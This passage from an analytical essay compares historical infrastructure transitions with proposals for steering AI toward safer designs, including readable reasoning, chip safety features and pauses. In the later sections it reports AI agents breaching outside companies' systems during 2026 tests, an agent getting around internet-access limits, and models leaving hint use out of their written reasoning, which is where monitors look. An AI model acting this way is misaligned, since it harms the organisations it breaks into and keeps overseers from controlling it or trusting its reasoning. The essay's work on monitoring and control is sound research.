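| AI infrastructure | Chips 5 or 6 years, buildings 25 to 40, gas plants about 40 | Chip designers, AI developers, data centre owners, utilities | Often for models, partly for chips | Undecided | Not begun | Unfinished |

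### Three different tasks

Some of these rows are hard to compare because people were attempting different things:

- **Choosing among designs before any is established.** Change is still cheap but evidence is scarce, as in the Collingridge dilemma. American officials faced this choice over reactors in the 1950s.
- **Changing what new units are like.** Owners keep what they have, and the old stock shrinks only as it wears out. Norway's tax breaks and the limits on CFC production worked this way.
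- **Replacing units already in service.** Somebody has to scrap or alter equipment that still works. Britain's gas conversion, its coal exit and the ARPANET's switch all required this.

Rapid adoption in new units can be mistaken for rapid change in the whole stock. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) gives the example of catalytic converters in the United States. Every new car had one within a year of the new rules, but converters took 10 years to reach 80% of the fleet and 20 years to reach 98%.

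Even replacing the stock may not change how people use it. In Brazil, flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol, ethanol or any mixture, made up 90% of new sales in 2009. A year later they were 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport.

IPv6 has a similar gap between the devices that support it and the networks that use it. British heating is at an earlier stage, because most new units are still gas boilers. AI's layers are at different stages. A developer can change the design of its next model within months, while a gas plant that opens this year is already in service.

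### Testing the explanations

The next table shows which of seven possible explanations were present. Several entries are judgement calls. "Early action" means action before the system had spread widely.

| Case | Cheap substitute | Few had to agree | Enforceable date | Losers paid | Old parts kept | Visible harm | Early action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Completed* | | | | | | | |
| British coal power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
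| Town gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| ARPANET | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| CFCs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Not completed* | | | | | | | |
| Norway's cars | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Reactors | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Car-dependent towns | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
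| British gas heating | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| IPv4 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

**A cheap substitute** helped in most of the completed changes. Purchase price seems to matter more than later savings. Grubler and colleagues cite Edwin Mansfield's 1968 study of 12 industrial innovations, in which doubling the initial investment slowed adoption unless profitability rose 2.3-fold. That fits the slow sales of heat pumps, which cost thousands of pounds more than a boiler. Leaded petrol is the weakest example of a cheap substitute helping, since some countries went on selling it for decades after one was available.

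**The number of decision-makers** affects how hard a system is to redirect, and it can be small even when the change affects many people. Britain's gas conversion reached millions of homes, but one public industry made the main decisions. Norway fits this explanation least well, because every car buyer chose separately and nearly all now choose electric cars. Once there were chargers, each buyer could switch without waiting for the others. IPv6 also depends on many separate decisions, but a network that adopts it gains little until others do. A large number of decision-makers is therefore a much bigger obstacle when each one's benefit depends on the rest.

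**Having an authority able to set a date** matches the outcomes best. All five completed changes had one, and none of the other five did. But governments tend to set firm dates for changes that already look achievable, so a date may partly be a sign that the case was easy. Governments also miss or weaken their dates. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) describes how Ontario promised in 2003 to close its coal plants by 2007 but finished in 2014, after investing more than $21 billion in cleaner power and $11 billion in the grid. The European Union is already weakening its 2035 date for cars. Norway again fits worst, because its parliament set a goal without a ban and sales changed anyway.

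**Compensating those who lose from a transition** is the explanation with the most systematic evidence, at least for coal. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) identified 43 countries with dated pledges to end coal power and 24 with public compensation for companies, workers or regions. Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge planned compensation. The plans totalled about $209 billion and averaged $37.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Much of this money is uncertain, because donors had initially committed only $16 billion of the $98 billion planned for Indonesia and Vietnam.

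Britain fits this explanation worst, since it paid the owners of its coal plants nothing for closing them. Its plants were old, so the owners had little left to lose. The study cannot establish that payment is necessary, as its title claims, because most of the pledges it covers are not yet due. It does suggest that governments with large, young coal fleets expect to have to pay. Nacke and colleagues calculate that similar payments to China and India would be as large as the world's total official development aid.

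The form of compensation may matter as well as the amount. In 1965 the Netherlands decided to close its coal mines, which eliminated about 75,000 mining-related jobs. The government retrained miners and moved state industries to the worst-affected regions. It also offered the state mining company, a likely opponent of the change, shares in the gas field that was replacing coal, which gave the company a reason to support it.

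**Keeping parts of the old system** reduced the cost of every completed change. Britain kept its gas pipes, for example, and the Montreal Protocol let people keep their refrigerators. The move from IPv4 to IPv6 fits this pattern least well, because IPv6 can use nearly all the same cables and computers and has still taken decades. Address translation let networks keep using IPv4, which also lowered the cost of not switching. Reusing old parts helps a change only if those parts don't also prolong the use of the system people are trying to replace.

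**Visible harm** helped to end the use of CFCs and lead, but town gas and the ARPANET's old protocol were replaced without any public alarm. Nuclear reactors fit this explanation worst, since two major accidents led to safety rules and cancelled orders but no move to other designs. Harm may also act slowly, by weakening support for a product before any law changes. Piggot and Erickson (2020), in *Breaking the habit of fossil-fueled development*, note that the United States banned the pesticide DDT only after more than a decade of campaigning, when its use was already falling.

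A crisis can also create urgency without favouring a better design. After the oil shock of the 1970s, Denmark's electricity went from 90% oil to 95% coal in five years, according to Sovacool.

The ARPANET fits the explanation that systems are easier to redirect early, because it changed its protocol while it was still small. IPv6 fits this explanation worst, because it was ready long before addresses ran out and networks still had little reason to adopt it. Late action sometimes worked well, as with CFCs and British coal. Acting early seems to matter most when people are still choosing a design. Once equipment is in service, its remaining life may matter more than how long ago the technology appeared.

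### The dispute over speed

Vaclav Smil, an energy researcher at the University of Manitoba, argues that large energy transitions take generations. In *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* (Scientific American, 2014), he measures each transition from the year a fuel reaches 5% of the world's supply. Coal reached 5% around 1840, 25% after 35 years and 50% after 60. Oil took 40 years to go from 5% to 25%, and natural gas took about 55. He expects any new source to need 50 to 75 years to gain a large share, partly because the existing fossil fuel system is worth at least $20 trillion. He concedes that these three cases do not determine how fast the next transition will be.

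In *Energy Transitions*, Smil (2020) also warns against generalising from single countries. Britain cut its annual carbon dioxide emissions by 190 million tonnes between 1992 and 2018, but India's grew by as much in under two years. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, summarises his later essay *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050*, which makes a similar point about the whole world. Fossil fuels' share of energy fell from nearly 86% in 1997 to about 82% in 2022, but the amount consumed rose by 55% between 1997 and 2023.

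Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy scholar, collected ten faster cases, which together affected almost a billion people. In nine of them, a technology grew from 1% to 25% of a national market in 1 to 16 years. The tenth was Ontario's exit from coal. Indonesia moved to bottled-gas stoves in 3 years, France to nuclear power in 11 and the United States to air conditioning in 16. Sovacool accepts that the measured speed of a transition depends heavily on what one counts. Oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of American energy supply, but most of the rise, from 2.4% to 24%, came between 1900 and 1925.

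Grubler and colleagues reply that these cases are smaller and simpler than a change of the whole energy system, and that most begin after other countries have done the slow early work. The period of trials and first sales averaged 22 years across 16 energy technologies. Grubler and colleagues also use transport in two countries with very different economies to show how complexity slows change. The figures are the years each change took to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent.

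| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrading existing railway track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 |
| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 |

They also object that Sovacool stops counting at 25%, while the studies he compares his cases with stop at 50%. They say this halves the measured time, so they double his figures. His cases, excluding Brazil and Kuwait, then take 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for earlier transitions in western Europe.

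Doubling the figures is too large a correction on the S-shaped logistic curve they use. On that curve, the ratio of new to old grows by the same factor every year. Going from 1% (a ratio of 1 to 99) to 25% (1 to 3) multiplies the ratio by 33, and going from 1% to 50% (1 to 1) multiplies it by 99. Reaching 25% therefore takes ln 33 ÷ ln 99, or 76%, of the time needed to reach 50%. The figures should rise by about a third, which gives a range of roughly 4 to 21 years.

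The choice of threshold therefore explains little of the gap. Natural gas took about six years to go from 5% of Dutch energy in December 1965 to 50% in 1971, while coal took 60 years to cover the same range worldwide. The other objections explain the difference better. The Netherlands is small and had just found a giant gas field, and other countries had already developed the equipment.

Newer research partly supports both sides. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) studied 43 notable declines of fossil fuels in electricity and found that they were faster in smaller countries and where demand grew slowly. They also report that half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C require coal in Asia to decline faster than in any of those cases. Many of the other declines in the scenarios have precedents only where countries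 replaced oil because they feared for their energy security.

Growth can be faster than decline. Wind and solar power rose from about 5% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 15% in 2024, while coal took 25 years to rise from 5% to 15% of total energy supply. Electricity is only part of that supply, so the comparison overstates how much faster wind and solar grew. It still counts against Smil's 2014 claim that renewables had no technical or financial reason to grow faster than earlier fuels.

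The phase-outs of lead and CFCs also took more than twice as long worldwide as in the countries that moved first. A government can plausibly finish a well-defined change within a decade or so, but its speed is a poor guide to how soon the rest of the world will follow.

### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases are too few to tell seven explanations apart. Even if each explanation either applied to a case or didn't, there would be 128 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten. For example, all five completed changes had an enforceable date, let people keep much of the old system and offered a substitute at a bearable cost. The date might have achieved nothing without the other two features.

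Most of the cases are also famous for having changed or for having failed to, so they are not a random sample. Researchers generally study successful innovations more than failed ones, a habit the sociologist Everett Rogers called "pro-innovation bias". Some apparent failures may still be in progress. Grubler and colleagues wrote in 2016 that India had seen no rapid change in household fuel like those in China and Indonesia, but India has since subsidised gas connections for about 100 million poor households. American suburbs are a different kind of case, because no government has made a sustained national attempt to redirect them.

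Nobody can observe what would have happened under different conditions. Britain's old coal plants might have closed by 2024 even without an official deadline, and IPv6 might have stalled even if someone had had the power to order its adoption.

Pairs of similar cases give somewhat better evidence. Britain's gas conversion and its move to heat pumps involve many of the same homes, and the ARPANET's switch and IPv6 both replace a network's basic protocol. In each pair, only the completed change had an organisation that could shut off the old system. But natural gas was also cheaper than town gas, while heat pumps often cost more than boilers to buy and run, and the ARPANET was a tiny fraction of the size of today's internet. The pairs therefore cannot separate the effect of authority from the effects of cost and scale.

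## Proposals to steer AI toward safer designs

Governments and companies mostly tried to redirect the systems described so far after those systems had spread. Some researchers hope to act earlier with AI by influencing which AI technologies arrive first.

### Differential technology development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for governments and research funders. They want to speed up three kinds of technology:

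- Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as catalytic converters did for car exhaust.
- Defensive technologies limit the damage when something goes wrong, as route checks do on the internet.
- Substitutes provide a similar service at lower risk, like unleaded petrol.

The idea of spreading defences is very old. Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, describes how the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China, taught threatened cities defensive warfare, hoping to make attacks impractical.

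The proposal depends on relative timing. If a dangerous capability is six years away and a protection against it is eight years away, people will be exposed for two years. Developing the protection two years sooner or delaying the capability by two years would close the gap, and neither requires anyone to give up a technology permanently.

The main objection is that safety research can also speed up dangerous capabilities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the present commercial race.

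Suppose, in the example, that a safety project brings the protection forward by three years and the danger by one. Both arrive in year five, so the gap still closes. If the project brings both forward by three years, the gap stays at two years and everyone has three years less to prepare. The objection therefore applies to particular projects more than to the whole idea, but a funder has to guess how far each date will move, and nobody can measure that well.

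Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission energy as their precedent, and they present the approach as one perspective among several, alongside wider governance. The history of solar power partly supports them. Germany's subsidies helped a cleaner substitute arrive sooner, but by 2000 the German government knew what harm it wanted to avoid and which technologies caused it, whereas people still disagree about both in the case of AI.

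### Waiting for evidence

If nobody knows whether a technology is harmful, it may be worth adopting it slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculated how slowly, using a model in which each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors using it by then will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after finding that pupils learned less.

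In their numerical example, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains each year, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which harm appears if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The brackets contain the long-run loss from being stuck. Damage is δ times what the new technology produces, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies.

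The example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. Harm would take 20 years to appear on average, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times its output, depending on the sector. Each quiet year makes harm less likely, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

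| Years without harm | New technology grows 0.6 points a year faster | 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first two decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities. When most of the benefit lies far in the future, a delay of a few years loses only a small part of it.

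Private firms would adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use by sector, or keeping it out of the sectors where it could do most harm until the risk looks low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on the assumption that evidence about harm builds up at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that people might learn more from early use. If people could learn about harm only from use, they would learn nothing by waiting.

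### Two designs, one ahead

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans starts from the opposite assumption, that people learn about AI's harms by using it. He finds that faster adoption is then generally better because problems come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if users can reverse their adoption.

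In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he adds a choice between two designs, A and B. Half of the users are better suited to each. Researchers choose which design to work on, and if they improve it, they can charge for the improvement for one period before it becomes free. Suppose A is already one step ahead. The researchers on each design then earn the following, measured in steps of quality:

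| Which designs advance | A's researchers earn | B's researchers earn |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Only A | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/4 |

If both advance, A is two steps up and B is one, so two-thirds of users choose A. B's researchers serve the remaining third and cannot charge much, because those users could switch to A. If the other design has an even chance of advancing, a success is worth 11/24 on average to A's researchers and 5/24 to B's.

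Researchers therefore move to A until crowding cancels its advantage. If a design's chance of advancing is the square root of its share of researchers, about 88% end up working on A. The model has no switching costs, so a small lead can attract most of the effort even without the sunk costs and incompatible equipment that protect a power station or a gas network from replacement. This concentration need not be wasteful, because under the square-root rule, and with no harm from either design, a planner maximizing total benefit would choose the same split.

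People also get most of their evidence about safety from the leading design. Gans assumes that if everyone uses A and no harm appears, people then know A is safe. If only half of them use it and no harm appears, an initial 20% estimate of the chance that A is unsafe falls to 11%. The estimate for B stays at 20%, so B looks riskier simply because nobody has used it. The utilities Cowan described had a similar reason to keep ordering light-water reactors.

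### Why Gans prefers liability to bans

Gans compares four policies for a case where people have discovered that A is harmful. If A's harm equals 1.5 steps of quality, A does more harm than good at its present quality of 1. Another advance would raise its quality to 2 and make it worth using despite the harm. Society therefore has a reason to keep improving A as well as to develop B.

Banning research on A is the worst of the four policies, because users keep using the existing harmful version. Banning the use of A is better, but it also rules out an improved version that would be worth having. A tax equal to the harm stops people using the existing version but still allows the improved one.

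Liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it happens, does at least as well as the tax in every case Gans considers. In his comparison, governments tax only harm they already know about, so B goes untaxed while its safety is uncertain. Under liability, a firm that expects to pay for future damage must consider B's risk from the start.

Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

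The ranking could change if the harm were catastrophic. Gans accepts that the case for bans grows stronger once a design's harm exceeds the most its improvement could justify, which in this model is two steps of quality. Liability also works only if the firm can pay. Suppose a design is worth 1 to its owner and has a 10% chance of causing damage of 100. The expected damage is 10, but if the firm can lose no more than the 1 it gained, it expects to pay only 0.1 and goes ahead.

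Courts must also be able to trace the damage to its source. A child with raised blood lead in 1975, for example, could not have shown which refiner's petrol was responsible. Users in Gans's model can also always abandon a design, unlike some in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

Liability and early use are therefore better suited to errors that show up quickly, affect few people and leave a solvent company to sue, while slow adoption is better suited to harm that is large and hard to undo. CFCs don't fit either model neatly, because scientists first warned of the harm from theory but discovered the ozone hole only after CFCs were in widespread use. A limited trial, such as the gas conversion on Canvey Island, can sometimes provide evidence from use without exposing everyone.

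### Four proposals

The main proposals for steering AI ask different people to act:

| Proposal | What must be chosen early | Who has to agree | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that answers questions without acting | Money and computing power for a rival design | Funders, and developers willing to use it | Alternatives to light-water reactors |
| Reasoning that people can read | To keep reasoning in words in the next models | A few leading developers | Gas appliances that could burn either gas |
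| Safety features in chips | Circuits and security keys, about two years ahead | Chip designers and several governments | Catalytic converters in new cars |
| A slower pace | Limits, and a way to check them | All leading developers and at least two governments | Production limits on CFCs |

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, has proposed an alternative to AI agents with his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. One part would generate possible explanations of the evidence and give each a probability. Another would answer questions by averaging over those explanations.

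Averaging across explanations matters when the system checks an agent's next action. Suppose that under the most likely explanation, which has a probability of 90%, the action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Under another, which has a probability of 10%, the chance is 30%. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so a limit of 1% would block the action, but a system that used only the most likely explanation would allow it.

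Critics point out that a user could turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step toward a goal and then taking that step. Customers also want AI that does the work for them, so a developer that offers only answers may lose business to one that offers agents.

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, most closely resembles the underfunded rivals of the light-water reactor. It started in 2025 with about $30 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

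But a Scientist AI would be easier to adopt than a new reactor, because a new AI design can run on existing chips and a developer could use it as a check on its agents without giving them up. Each developer would also gain some protection without waiting for the others.

### Readable reasoning

Many leading models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer. People or other AI systems can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a fragile opportunity and ask developers to consider it when they choose how to train and design models.

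Developers could lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading its written steps in at least two ways. Some kinds of training may make those steps a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Developers may also adopt designs that do more of their reasoning in numbers people cannot read, if those designs prove cheaper or more capable.

Even now, the reasoning steps that models write out are incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked for cases in which a model had used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment gives reason not to assume that nothing is wrong just because the written steps mention no problem.

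The closest precedent is the agreement by Britain's appliance makers to build cookers and heaters that could burn either gas. A commitment to readable reasoning would similarly keep an option open.

A developer can choose to keep its own models' reasoning readable, but this becomes harder to sustain if a rival gains a large advantage from unreadable reasoning. Because developers replace models often, they could lose readability within a year or so, but each new model also gives them a chance to restore it.

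### Safety features in chips

Chips offer a physical way to control AI development. Designers could build them to confirm their location, report how much computing they have done, or require a renewable licence for very large training runs.

A location check can rely on the speed of signals. A trusted server sends a coded message, and the chip replies using a secret key that nobody should be able to copy. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, since a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

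Such a feature would spread through new chips as catalytic converters spread through new cars, but faster because AI computing is growing quickly. Older chips without it could still be used to train dangerous models.

Few companies design advanced AI chips, so agreement is easier than it was for IPv6. But Chinese developers can increasingly buy from Huawei, and American rules do not bind Huawei's designers. Nvidia has also publicly objected to "kill switches" and hidden access, arguing that attackers could exploit them. An intruder was able to disrupt Orange Spain because of a weak password, which partly supports that objection. A feature that only reports location is less dangerous if attackers gain control of it than one that can shut chips down, but it also gives regulators less control.

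### The pauses of 2026

Two AI developers paused some training in 2026 after models they were testing breached other organisations' systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during tests, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

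In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company paused training again and promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

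These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop. A company can halt a training run and restart it later without altering anyone's cooker or cutting off a town's electricity.

A developer's promise to add safeguards is weak evidence that it will change direction. OpenAI promised more safeguards for the kind of system it already had, much as governments responded to reactor accidents by adding rules for existing designs. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

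The pauses were also short. A leading developer can often pause for two weeks and keep its lead, but the lead changes so often that a developer that stopped alone for a year would have to expect several rivals to pass it. Anthropic had already changed its policy for this reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead.

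On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company could take by itself, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors might reveal that a company is ignoring its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the kind of power ARPANET's managers had to disconnect a site that missed the deadline.

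The southern American railways changed gauge by voluntary agreement in 1886, but their incentives differed from those of AI developers. A railway that kept the old gauge after its neighbours had moved their rails lost through traffic, whereas an AI developer whose rivals have slowed down may gain by speeding up. The Montreal Protocol dealt with that kind of incentive by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. An agreement on AI's pace would probably need a comparable penalty, along with a reliable way to detect large training runs.

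### Competition and early rules

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a general reason to expect such agreements to fail. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argues that economic and military competition can determine which technologies spread, regardless of what most people intend. Groups may be free to reject a powerful technology, but those that adopt it can outgrow or defeat the others.

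Suppose nine equally large developers choose a safer design and grow by 20% a year, while a tenth ignores safety and grows by 40%. The tenth starts with 10% of the market. Even if the other nine all keep the safer design, the tenth has 34% of the market after ten years, and after about 14 it is larger than the other nine combined.

In Dafoe's account, the effect of competition is clearest over long periods and large populations, so a company or country can still make real choices in the short run. He was also one of Sandbrink's co-authors, and evidently thinks people can sometimes affect the timing of technologies.

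The historical cases suggest when his argument is strongest. Rivalry with the Soviet Union hurried the United States into civilian nuclear power before the Atomic Energy Commission thought it was ready. But Candu reactors survived in a protected market, and limits on CFCs changed which products were profitable. Refrigerants still competed after 1987, under rules that penalised the most harmful ones.

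In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to forecasts that treat society as passive while AI advances. He expects unions, protest movements and governments to redirect it in different ways in different countries. He also argues that early decisions about training data, design and whether to release a model's weights leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. This claim is plausible, but he supports it mainly with historical analogies and does not measure how long such imprints last.

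Other sceptics worry that early intervention will succeed but lock in a poor design. Britain's electricity laws of the 1880s kept London's networks small for decades, and American nuclear rules developed around light-water reactors. The European Union's AI Act may already be another example. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models compute for longer when they answer, and a threshold based on training does not count this computation.

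The European Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, which follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable. A rule that states a required result, such as keeping an agent within its authorised limits, would leave more room for new designs than a rule that prescribes how to build the agent. But compliance is harder to test, because regulators can check a chip's circuits more easily than they can establish how an agent will behave in every situation.

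### MacAskill on choices that persist

The philosopher William MacAskill expects the effects of some choices made this century to last far longer than any power station. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

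He is mainly concerned with values and political power, but part of his argument applies to technology. A government could train an advanced AI to enforce a set of rules, store copies in several places, and use the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Equipment eventually wears out, which gives its owner a chance to replace it, but software copied this way might never provide that chance.

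MacAskill also describes how temporary control could become permanent. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40. For control to last indefinitely, the risk of failure must fall quickly. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten stages is about 35%. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of continuing indefinitely is about 81%.

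MacAskill argues that advanced AI could reduce those risks by preventing rebellion, planning mistakes and unexpected threats. Nobody has built an institution of this kind, so his estimate rests on reasoning about future technology, and the infrastructure cases cannot test it. IPv4 is a milder precedent. It is also software that never wears out, and it has lasted more than forty years without anyone enforcing its use.

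MacAskill's view can be reconciled with Dafoe's. Dafoe expects competition to undo choices that put a group at a disadvantage. MacAskill says competition was one of the main causes of past change, and he thinks choices could persist if a single power came to dominate or if defence became so strong that no rival could conquer another. Neither condition holds among AI developers today, so a company that picks a safer design now cannot count on it lasting unless the design also sells well or the company's rivals have to meet the same standard.
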